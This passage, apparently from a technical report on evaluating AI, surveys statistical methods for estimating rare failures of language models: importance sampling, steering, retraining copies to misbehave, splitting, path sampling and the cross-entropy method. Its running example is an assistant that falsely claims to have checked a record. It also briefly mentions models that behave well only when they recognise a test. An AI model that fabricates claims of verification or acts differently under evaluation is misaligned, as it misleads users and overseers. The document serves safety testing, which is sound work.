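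They propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small group and a large one, forecast the large group's highest scores from the small group, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They block adjustments that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. But the training set has to contain the rare kind of input, so the headquarters would need to know about time-outs before it could train the assistant to fail predictably during them.

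The forecast also assumes that later inputs come from the same population as the test inputs, but a crisis or a new use would change that population. For the staff assistant, a high forecast would be a good reason to delay its release and examine the requests with the highest scores. A low forecast should not replace any of the 299,572 clean trials, since it could be low simply because the sample contained no time-out request. Jones and colleagues also suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, when new requests would gradually fill such gaps.

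### Many attempts at the same input

Related forecasts cover repeated attempts with the same input. If p is an input's elicitation probability, the share of inputs that have not failed after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over all inputs. This share depends on how many inputs have p close to zero.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that the elicitation probabilities of harmful queries follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share that has not failed is then approximately

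[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts cut the share to a tenth of its earlier value. If α is 0.1, they cut it by only 37%.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves more generally that the negative logarithm of the average success rate after k attempts at each problem follows a power law, k^(−b), if and only if the distribution of single-attempt success rates is itself a power law near zero, with exponent b − 1. This forecast isn't interchangeable with Jones and colleagues' worst-query forecast, because success over many attempts depends on the most resistant inputs and the worst query depends on the least resistant ones.

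Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit a similar beta model to a small number of attempts and allocate more of those attempts to the harder problems. This makes good use of limited data, but a beta distribution cannot represent inputs that can never fail. The staff assistant receives 900,000 requests a year that can never fail because they involve no record. After a hundred clean replies, a request with an elicitation probability of zero looks the same as one with a probability of 1 in a million, even though the latter would have about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million further attempts.

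## How can rare outputs be estimated for a single prompt?

Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues start from an elicitation probability for each test prompt, and plain sampling is a slow way to measure small ones. If a tester sends one request n times and its elicitation probability is p, the standard error of the measured failure share, divided by p, is

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

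A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 observed failures, however rare failures are. If a request produces a false claim once in a million replies, the headquarters would need to sample about 100 million replies, as many as the staff assistant writes in a century. At the price Broadwater estimated for a small model, measuring that one request would cost about $8,400.

Statisticians have long used two techniques, importance sampling and splitting, to make a rare event common in a simulation and then correct the estimate for that change. In 2026 several groups adapted these techniques to language models. The adapted methods hold the prompt fixed and leave averaging over prompts as a separate problem.

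### Sampling from a different model

A language model writes a reply one piece of text, or token, at a time. The probability of a whole reply y, written P(y), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Let h(y) be 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

p = Σ P(y) · h(y), summed over all possible replies

Importance sampling draws replies from another distribution, Q, in which failures are common. Statisticians call Q the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

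p = Σ Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)] · h(y)

This is an average over replies from the proposal, so a tester can estimate it from n of them:

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) · h(yᵢ), where w(y) = P(y)/Q(y)

The ratio w(y) is the importance weight. If the proposal produces a particular failing reply 1,000 times as often as the tested model does, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failing reply that the tested model can.

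In the ideal case, every failure has the same weight. Suppose the tested model fails once in a million replies and the proposal fails in 10% of its replies. The weight of each failure is then 0.000001/0.1, or 1 in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 replies from the proposal would contain about 100 failures, and the relative error would be √(0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or about 9.5%. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 times as many replies for similar accuracy.

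### When the weights mislead

Real weights are never all equal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If r is the share of the proposal's replies that fail, then

(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where D is the variance of the weights among failing replies, divided by the square of their mean. Making failures more common reduces both terms, but only if D does not grow in the process.

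The weight of a reply is a product of one ratio per token, so it can grow quickly. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000.

A more dangerous error arises when the proposal rarely produces one form of the failure. Suppose the assistant makes explicit false claims ("I checked the record") and implied ones ("the record shows June 12"), each once in 2 million replies. The proposal produces explicit claims in 10% of its replies but implied ones in only 1 in 100,000. An explicit claim then has a weight of 0.000005, and an implied one has a weight of 0.05, which is 10,000 times larger.

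With 1,000 replies per test, 99 tests out of 100 will contain no implied claim and will give about half the true rate, with an apparent error of 10%. The remaining test will give an estimate about 50 times too high. The average over many tests is exactly right, but a tester who runs only one will almost certainly get the low estimate.

Testers often check the weights by calculating an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which falls when a few weights dominate. That doesn't help here, because all the observed weights in the 99 tests are equal, which puts the effective sample size at its maximum. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that observed weights can't show whether the proposal covers failures that nobody has observed. If the proposal could never make an implied claim, every test's estimate would be too low by half, and drawing more replies from that proposal wouldn't reveal the error.

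### Steering the tested model

A good proposal should fail often but otherwise write much like the tested model. Angell and colleagues build one by steering the tested model. They average its internal activations separately over safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of it to the activations as the model writes.

Two adjustments limit the size of the weights. At each token, the proposal mixes the steered model's probabilities with the original's, and after a chosen number of tokens it switches entirely to the original model. If the original supplies half of the mixture, no single token can multiply the weight by more than 2. Over 200 tokens the weight could still reach 2²⁰⁰, but if the switch comes after 10 tokens, the maximum is 1,024. An automated search uses a tenth of the queries to choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching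 point.

Angell and colleagues tested five models with roughly 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 replies per query from each proposal and compared the resulting estimates with those from 10,000 plain replies from the original model. Most of the estimates agreed, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It also worked on 20 leading but harmless prompts for each of two behaviors closer to the staff assistant's failure, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. The savings were larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

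The comparison supports the method down to a rate of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 plain replies contain one failure on average, and observing one failure is compatible with any true rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison excluded queries with no failures in 10,000 replies, although testers most need a better method for those queries. Some published estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one query to the model Phi-4, which is too low to check by plain sampling.

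An estimate for one prompt may say little about similar prompts. Another model reworded the same query 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and the highest estimate among the rewordings was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher than for the original.

### Retraining a copy

Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, changes the model's learned parameters instead of its activations. It trains a copy of the tested model to produce the event more often. In each of 300 rounds, the copy writes 128 replies. Training then raises a score correlated with the event and penalizes departures from the original model's token probabilities. The penalty becomes stronger when the importance weights grow uneven. After training, the tester draws fresh replies from the copy and reweights them as usual.

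The tester needs the score because the event is so rare that early rounds would contain no examples to learn from. The score doesn't have to match the event exactly. If it is also high for some harmless replies, the tester only wastes samples, but if it is low for one form of the failure, the copy won't learn to produce that form more often. For example, a score based on the phrase "I checked" would miss replies that only imply the claim.

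To test the method on very rare events, Yang and colleagues needed events whose probability they could also estimate in another way. They mostly used the appearance of a chosen token in a reply of 10 to 50 tokens. At each position, the model computes the probability that this token comes next. Adding up those probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, even from replies in which the token never appears. For the rarest events they reported, near 1 in a billion, these estimates had relative errors of about 1%.

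The experiments covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion. The accuracy target was loose, requiring 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. Plain sampling needs about 3/p replies to meet this target, the same number the rule of three gives. The table shows three of the events in which GPT-2 had to produce three given tokens in order.

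| Probability of the event | Plain replies needed | Replies needed after training | Saving in computation, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | None (59 times more expensive) |
| 3 in 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| 1.3 in a million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

Training the copy saves compute only when the event is rare enough. For single tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token replies, the method needed about 1,100 replies, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Even with training included, the method used about 950 times less compute. The gains were smaller on Gemma-2, and smaller still when three tokens had to appear in any order, because the copy then had to cover more ways for the event to occur.

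These are the best-verified results at such low probabilities, but a token is a much simpler target than a false claim because its training score is obvious and a program can recognize it without error. Yang and colleagues describe realistic failures with known probabilities as an unsolved problem for evaluation.

### Splitting one rare event into steps

Splitting keeps the original model and divides the route to the failure into stages. Suppose a false claim requires six steps, such as giving up on the lookup, leaving out the error message and stating a date anyway, and each step has a 1 in 10 chance of following the one before. The probability of the failure is then 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million.

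The tester starts 1,000 runs and finds that about 100 reach the first step. Copying these brings the number back to 1,000, and the copies continue independently. About 100 reach the second step, and so on. Multiplying the six measured shares gives the estimate. In the ideal case, where the stages are independent and every run at a given step has the same chance of going further, the relative error is about

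√(6 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)) ≈ 23%

This takes 6,000 partial runs. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million complete replies for the same accuracy.

The method is much less reliable if the steps don't measure progress toward the failure. Suppose only 1 in 100 of the runs that reach the first step has any real chance of ending in a false claim. A group of 100 survivors then has a 37% chance of containing none of these runs, and copying the others won't help.

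*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible version that needs no fixed steps. The method starts with N partial replies, each with weight 1/N, and extends them a few tokens at a time. At each checkpoint, it sorts the partial replies into bins by how likely each seems to fail. It then copies or drops replies at random so that every bin holds about the same number, while the total weight in each bin stays the same. If 10 of 1,000 equally weighted replies look likely to fail and 990 don't, the next stage has 500 of each, and the 500 that look likely to fail still carry 1% of the total weight. The estimate is the total weight of the finished replies that fail.

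Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average no matter how the tester sorts the replies, though poor sorting makes it noisier, sometimes much noisier. They tested several ways of sorting on a small story-writing model, which wrote a toxic continuation of one prompt about 1.24 times in 100,000.

| How the method sorted partial replies | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
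|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 |
| By the toxicity score of the text so far | 0.38 |
| By the model's activations at first, then by toxicity score | 1.0 to 2.2 |

The toxicity score works badly at the start because the first few words of a toxic story look like those of any other story. Activations seem to contain earlier signs of how the text will continue.

The best version was only twice as efficient as plain sampling, but it rarely gave an estimate of zero. With the same budget of 14,336 replies, it returned zero in 2.9% of tests, while plain sampling would find no toxic story in about 84%. The published estimates from Angell and colleagues' method varied more on this prompt than plain sampling estimates would, so the method's tenfold saving may not carry over to every model and event. Small differences between the average estimates mean little because the reference value is based on only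 13 toxic stories among about a million replies.

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, with three categories of harmful request and 1,024 samples per run. Its average estimates were within 14% to 26% of the reference values. But the failure rates ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, and at the highest rate, plain sampling with the same budget would have had a relative error of only about 16%.

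With weighted ensemble sampling, if the headquarters decides after the test that implied claims also count as false claims, it can rescore the same weighted replies, because the tested model wrote all of them. In a story experiment, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxicity until the rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Estimates from the reused weighted ensemble samples were off by 1% to 14%, while the estimate from the steered proposal, which was built for the narrower definition, was 58% too low.

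### Rewriting part of a reply

Path sampling, which comes from the study of rare events in physics and chemistry, works on complete replies. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, begin with an ordinary reply, cut it at a random point and have the model write a new ending. They then compare the two versions on a score that measures how extreme the behavior is. In the simplest form, with replies of fixed length, the method accepts the new version if its score is at least as high, and otherwise with probability

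exp(−b × drop in score)

where b sets how strongly the process favors extreme replies. Over many rewrites, it samples each reply in proportion to P(y) · exp(b × score). Dorman and colleagues run the process at several values of b, discard runs that have not settled down, and combine the rest with some ordinary replies to recover the original probabilities.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tests its method on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. The unwanted behavior was hard-to-read text, measured by a standard formula based on the length of words and sentences. The researchers generated about 8 million completions of a single opening, using about as many tokens as 4 million plain completions, and estimated probabilities far too small for the plain sample to measure. A conference summary of the paper gives the rarest as about one in a hundred trillion.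 The method also produces examples of the rare outputs. Many of the least readable stories repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model gave these texts surprisingly high probabilities.

The most extreme estimates are rough. Some estimates in the tail changed by nearly 100% when Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of rewriting steps, so the researchers claim only that the order of magnitude is likely right. There are no independent values to check the estimates against.

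Readability also suits the method unusually well, because a slightly harder text is a step toward a much harder one. Yang and colleagues applied path sampling to their token events, with somewhat more computation than their own method used. It estimated moderately common events accurately but found no cases of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. This evidence is limited because Yang and colleagues developed a competing method and tested path sampling with only one amount of computation. Still, a plausible explanation is that a chosen token is either present or absent, so there are no intermediate steps for path sampling to follow. The same is true of a false claim. Dorman and colleagues say such behaviors need a substitute score that rises smoothly as a reply gets closer to the failure.

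### Why a lower bound cannot certify safety

All these estimates can be too low by chance. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the true probability of harm for a given prompt.

Search methods treat the possible replies as a tree in which each branch is a possible next token with a known probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that text. Suppose a search finds three different harmful texts, none of which is the beginning of another, with probabilities of 2, 1 and 0.5 in 10 million. The model's total probability of harm is then at least 3.5 in 10 million. The search uses the model's activations to try promising branches first. If it searches poorly, this lower bound is looser but still valid. Unlike a 95% confidence bound, it has no sampling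 error, so it can be wrong only if the grader makes mistakes.

Such a lower bound can prove that a prompt is dangerous, but not that it is safe. If the limit for a request is 1 in a million and the harmful branches found so far add up to 3 in a million, the assistant has failed the requirement. But a small bound can result from either a safe model or a weak search. A lower bound of 1 in a billion is compatible with a true probability of 1 in a billion or 1 in 10, because the unexplored branches may contain any amount of harm.

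To prove a low upper bound on the probability of harm, the tester would have to show that nearly all of the tree, measured by probability, is harmless. That is hard for long replies because the probability is spread over so many of them. Even if the model gives its preferred token a probability of 90% at every position, its most likely 200-token reply has a probability of less than 1 in a billion. *Beaver* describes a verifier that explores the tree and keeps proven bounds on the probability that an output satisfies a rule. It handles rules that no continuation can satisfy once a partial text has broken them, such as a ban on a word. Honesty isn't always such a rule, since an assistant can falsely claim to have checked a record and correct itself in the next sentence.

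The rule of three is still the practical way to get an upper bound on the failure rate for one prompt. A bound of 1 in a million takes about 3 million replies from the tested model with no failures. A thousand failure-free replies from a proposal can't replace them, because they only bound the proposal's failure rate, and the tested model may fail in ways that the proposal rarely does.

A lower bound on the number of replies a prompt takes to produce an unsafe one would be more useful for safety than a lower bound on harm. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) treat this number as a survival time because many prompts produce no unsafe reply within any practical number of samples.

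### What the vendor has to provide

A government tester may only be able to send prompts to a vendor's model and read the replies, which rules out most of these methods.

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Replies |
| Path sampling, basic form | Replies, and a way to restart one partway through |
| Weighted ensemble, sorted by a grader's score | The same |
| Weighted ensemble, sorted by activations | Activations as well |
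| Steering | Token probabilities, and activations that the tester can change |
| Iterative Unalignment | Token probabilities, and a copy of the model to retrain |
| Exact lower bound | Token probabilities, and activations to guide the search |

Dorman and colleagues say their basic method works through an ordinary programming interface. The interface must let the tester supply the beginning of a reply for the model to continue, which some vendors don't allow. The version of weighted ensemble sampling that needs no activations was less efficient than plain sampling in the story test above. Angell and colleagues suggest that future work could build proposals from supplied openings and output probabilities alone, which would at least avoid needing the model's weights.

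Token probabilities must cover everything the model writes, including private reasoning that a vendor may hide. For an agent, they must cover every turn. If the record system behaves the same way under both models, its responses cancel out of the importance weight, but the weight for a long task is still a product of many token ratios. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations but did not test either.

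The probabilities also have to apply to the system that officers will use, including its temperature setting and filters. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, the same model and prompt produced no harmful replies at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0.

If the vendor won't share its model, it could run the estimator itself and give the tester the sampled replies with their probabilities under both models. The tester could then recompute the estimate and ask the vendor to rescore a few texts the tester chooses. This would catch arithmetic mistakes, but not a proposal that rarely produces implied claims. To check for that, the tester should write some implied claims by hand and ask for their importance weights. Very large weights would show that the proposal has this problem.

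## How can rare failures be estimated across many prompts?

A failure rate is an average over requests, so an accurate elicitation probability for one request answers only a small part of the headquarters' question. Importance sampling can choose prompts as well as replies. The tester draws prompts from a proposal Q that favors likely failures, then reweights the results to recover the original distribution D:

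failure rate = Σ Q(x) · [D(x)/Q(x)] · p(x), summed over all inputs x

As before, p(x) is the elicitation probability of input x. To use the formula, the tester must know D(x) for every prompt that Q produces.

### Why the prompts need a known distribution

Suppose a search program writes "Confirm the June 12 pallets, the general is waiting" and the staff assistant replies with a false claim. If officers send that exact prompt once in a million requests, it contributes a million times as much to the overall failure rate as it would if they sent it once in a trillion. We can't estimate how often they send it from past requests, because most possible sentences have never appeared in them.

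If the headquarters treats its log of a million requests as the whole distribution, each request has a known share of 1 in a million. The tester could then draw half of 2,000 test requests from the log's 100 time-outs. These would produce about 50 false claims, each weighted by 1/5,000, for an estimated rate of 5 in a million. Drawing evenly from the log would take about 10 million requests to produce as many false claims from time-outs. But the other 1,000 test requests would almost certainly miss the false claims that occur in ordinary lookups, so the estimate would be half the true rate.

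A log also gives no weight to prompts that aren't in it. To study new prompts, researchers define an artificial distribution, called a reference distribution, with a formula for drawing or weighting prompts. The resulting estimate applies to that distribution, which may be very different from actual use.

### Random inputs and one target token

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a very simple version of the problem, estimating how often a model would choose a particular target token when given random inputs. They drew each token of an input independently from a fixed list of frequencies. One of their eight input distributions consisted of random Spanish tokens, and another began with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continued with random capitals and punctuation. The model always chose its most probable next token, so only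 the input was random.

The three models were tiny, with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the targets' probabilities, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model runs, usually too few for plain sampling to produce the target even once.

Their simpler form of importance sampling adjusts each position in the input separately:

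1. Draw 256 inputs from the current proposal.
2. Use gradients, which measure how small changes in the input affect the output, to estimate how much each possible token would raise the model's score for the target.
3. Set each token's new probability in proportion to its original probability times exp(s/T), where s is the estimated rise and T controls how strongly the proposal favors helpful tokens.
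4. Repeat this for 256 batches and average the reweighted results.

If T is 1, a token that raises the score by 2 becomes about seven times as likely relative to a token with no effect. This form works poorly if the target appears only when two tokens occur together, so the other form takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time. It accepts or rejects each change much as path sampling does with replies, so it spends more time on inputs that give the target a high score.

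### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the target output, which can be practically impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly trace back to an input. The probability of a given code is still easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

Their alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an input that produces the target. The main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's activations just before the output for about 65,000 random inputs. It splits each set of activations into a part along a direction that favors the target and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder, making about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and calculates the share that would produce the target.

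Suppose the target appears only if each of the two parts takes a value that occurs in 1 input out of 1,000. If the parts are independent, the target's probability is 1 in a million, and 65,000 real inputs would probably not produce it. But about 65 of the first parts and 65 of the second would have the required values, and pairing them gives more than 4,000 artificial cases. If the parts aren't independent, the estimate can be wrong however many inputs the tester adds. In Wu and Hilton's tests, QLD improved with more samples but leveled off before it matched importance sampling.

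They scored an estimate e of a true probability r with the formula

r/e − ln(r/e) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table shows the averages over the eight distributions.

| Method (lower scores are better) | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the target's shortfall | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
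| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best. The random walk had a clear lead on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

Wu and Hilton hope that such methods could eventually detect a model that behaves well only while it recognizes a test. The tester would define a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some probability, then check whether the model has any chance of taking a catastrophic action on inputs drawn from it. They note that the definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that the model couldn't meet it by accident. A false claim about a supply record would not qualify. A bound under a very wide distribution would also be a poor guide to rates in use, where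 some requests may be many millions of times as common as they are in that distribution.

### Scoring the same methods again

The 2024 ranking depended on an adjustment to the estimates. Importance sampling often returned zero because it found no input that produced the target, and the scoring formula doesn't work with an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore applied a fitted formula, axᶜ + b, to each method's estimates before scoring them, so each zero became b, a small positive probability.

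In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that this fitting uses the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. They also fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's results. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in the same routine but didn't expect them to matter.

Parulekar and Liu score the unadjusted estimates with

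∫ (t − r)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = r to t = e

and multiply the result by r^(α−2) so that the rarest targets count about as much as the others. The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the estimate is zero. If α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs about as much as one ten times too high. If α is 2, underestimates cost more, and the score is almost the same as Wu and Hilton's.

They also propose a method that applies splitting to activations. It starts with 2,000 activations from random inputs and measures how far the target token's score is below the highest-scoring token's. It keeps the closest 40%, copies them to get back to 2,000, and moves the copies in small random steps. It rejects any step that falls back below the current threshold, and favors activations that are likely under a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs. It repeats this until the target has the highest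 score, then multiplies the shares that survived each round to estimate the probability. Estimating a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

With roughly equal costs for overestimates and underestimates, importance sampling fell from first place to last.

| Method (lower scores are better) | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 225 | 443 | 707 |
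| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Splitting on activations | 17 | 51 | 28 |

When underestimates were penalized more heavily than overestimates, QLD scored best on all three models because it tends to estimate too high. An organization might prefer a method that errs that way. But QLD's average scores of about 2,000 on the two-layer model and 860 on the four-layer model are possible only if some of its estimates were far too low, so it doesn't provide a dependable upper bound.

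The advantage of splitting over QLD is also less certain than it appears from the table. For a target with a probability of 1 in a billion, the 4.3 billion reference inputs contain only about four cases, so the value treated as the truth has a random error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest cases, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD with the same amount of compute. It still did better when they gave extra weight to the rarest remaining targets.

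The estimate for any one target can be badly wrong. In repeated tests, the standard deviation of splitting's errors across targets ranged from a factor of about 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and distribution. Five runs on the same target gave almost the same answer, so agreement between runs does not show that an estimate is accurate. Much of the error probably comes from the assumed distribution of activations. In a check on random hexadecimal text, 1 of 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low under the standard assumption, compared with 11 of 12 under a normal distribution.

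### Learning which problems fail

A tester can also use replies alone to learn where failures concentrate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, did this with school mathematics problems. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, the same as the headquarters' limit of 1 failure in 100,000. They turned nine problems into templates with varying names and numbers. Each template had about 100,000 versions, all equally likely under the reference distribution.

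A few values caused most of the failures. In one template, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In another, 86% of the errors by Qwen2.5-Math-7B occurred when a recipe's ratio contained exactly one cup of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons for no reason.

The cross-entropy method finds such values automatically. It samples a set of problems and records which values appear in the failures. For each blank in the template, it corrects for how often the current proposal already uses those values, then moves the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way toward them. After ten rounds, the tester mixes some of the original distribution back in to limit the importance weights.

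Kim and colleagues compared how many problems this method and even sampling needed for an equally narrow confidence interval. Most reductions were greater than a factor of 2. The largest, a factor of 156, came from one template with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. No other pair of model and template had a reduction greater than a factor of about 17, and some had none. These figures use the best settings for each case, so a tester who has to choose the settings in advance might get a smaller reduction.

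The estimates were precise enough to separate models that all scored above 99.9%. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on about 1 problem in 3,900, Gemini on 1 in 3,000 and Qwen on 1 in 1,600, all well short of a 99.999% success rate.

Kim and colleagues counted a problem as failed only if the model lost or tied a majority vote among several of its own answers. This makes their experiment less relevant to the staff assistant, because an officer reads only one reply. Voting removes occasional errors and leaves consistent ones, so for Qwen on one template, the saving rose from a factor of 3.7 with 4 votes to 16.4 with 16. If a request during a time-out produces a false claim in 1 reply out of 20, the chance that at least 8 of 16 replies contain one is about 1 in 3 million, so voting would hide the failure that the headquarters wants to count. Kim and colleagues expect their method to be less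 effective without voting.

The method also needs failures to update the proposal, so a round with none leaves it unchanged. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten rounds of 10,000 prompts each would have a 37% chance of producing no failures.

### Very long replies to random prompts

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, introduced RARETRAP, a method that builds prompts from random numbers instead of templates. It uses a second model, the surrogate, to turn the numbers into text:

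1. Draw 200 random numbers from a normal distribution.
2. Use a fixed formula to convert them into 40 points in the space where the surrogate represents its tokens. Replace each point with the nearest token to make a prompt, which doesn't have to make sense.
3. Send 1,000 of these prompts to the tested model and score the severity of each reply, for example by its length.
4. Keep the 100 most severe cases and change their numbers slightly, rejecting any change whose reply falls below the new threshold. The procedure also accounts for how likely the new numbers were to begin with.
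5. Repeat until enough replies reach the level that counts as a failure.

This is splitting applied to prompts, so each round of selection multiplies the estimate by 0.1. A failure was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, three rounds and a final failure share of 33.5% gave an estimated rate of 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one failure. GPT-5.4 had an estimated rate of 1.3% at its highest effort setting.

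Eshra and colleagues also tested 10 open-weight models for both very long replies and extreme repetition. Their estimates depended heavily on which surrogate they used to build the prompts.

| Rate of replies of at least 20,000 tokens | Tested model as surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
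| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

The choice of surrogate can also change how two models compare. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B had similar rates of extreme repetition, 5.7% and 5.0%, when the prompts came from Qwen3-0.6B. With prompts from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rates were 0.61% and 0.09%, about a sevenfold difference.

Eshra and colleagues describe their results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common the behavior is in deployment. The prompts are unusual, since the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude. The average estimates agreed with plain sampling in all four configurations where the researchers compared them, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

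This method suits excessive length because a reply of 8,000 tokens is partway to one of 20,000. Like path sampling, it is harder to apply to false claims, which have no obvious scale of this kind. Random strings of tokens would also rarely contain a question about a record.

### From wrong answers to false claims

The methods that work through an ordinary interface are the cross-entropy method and RARETRAP.

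| Method | Failures tested | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over input tokens | A single token | Gradients and the model's scores for each token |
| QLD and splitting on activations | A single token | Activations and the model's output layer |
| Cross-entropy method | Wrong answers to mathematics problems | Replies, and a template with known probabilities |
| RARETRAP | Very long or repetitive replies | Replies, and an open model to build the prompts |

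A program can recognize all these failures without judging what a reply means. Wu and Hilton suggest extending their approach to complicated behaviors by using another model to define them. For example, code would count as buggy if GPT-4 answers "yes" when asked whether it contains bugs. A tester could define deception the same way, but would then be estimating how often the grader answers "yes", including its false alarms. For the staff assistant, it would be better to start with a program that checks explicit claims against the log.

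The cross-entropy method seems the most promising of the four for the headquarters, if it scores single replies. The tester could write requests with blanks for the item, the date and the urgency, and add the state of the record system as another variable. The tester would then fit the sampling proposal to the values that go with false claims, and use the log to estimate how often those values occur in use.

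Those frequencies have to include how often the values occur together. In the earlier factorial example, requests during a time-out produced 90 false claims per 1,000 if they were urgent and 10 if they weren't. Suppose that half of the requests during time-outs are urgent, compared with a tenth of all requests. A tester who treated urgency and time-outs as independent would estimate 1.8 false claims from time-outs per million requests, when the true number is 5.

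## What does a deliberate search for failures prove?

The cross-entropy method steers its sampling toward failures and records how likely each problem was to begin with, so the tester can reweight the results into a failure rate. Most people who look for failures in language models keep no such record. They read the last reply, change the request in whatever way looks promising, and try again. This is adaptive search, in which each result guides the next test toward likely failures. It may find a false claim in an afternoon, while random requests to the staff assistant would take weeks to produce one. But the result is harder to interpret, particularly if the search finds nothing.

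### The most probable path to a collision

Researchers developed adaptive stress testing for aircraft collision avoidance. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to tell pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The tests searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

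A simulated encounter unfolds in steps, and at each step chance determines such things as sensor errors and pilots' responses. In adaptive stress testing, a search program makes these choices instead. It earns the logarithm of the probability of each choice, and a severe penalty if the encounter ends without a near collision. Since

log P(path) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

the near collision with the highest total score is also the most probable one. For example, three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 1 in 1,000. A path with one freak disturbance (0.0001) and two ordinary ones (0.9 each) is about 12 times less likely, so the search prefers the first path.

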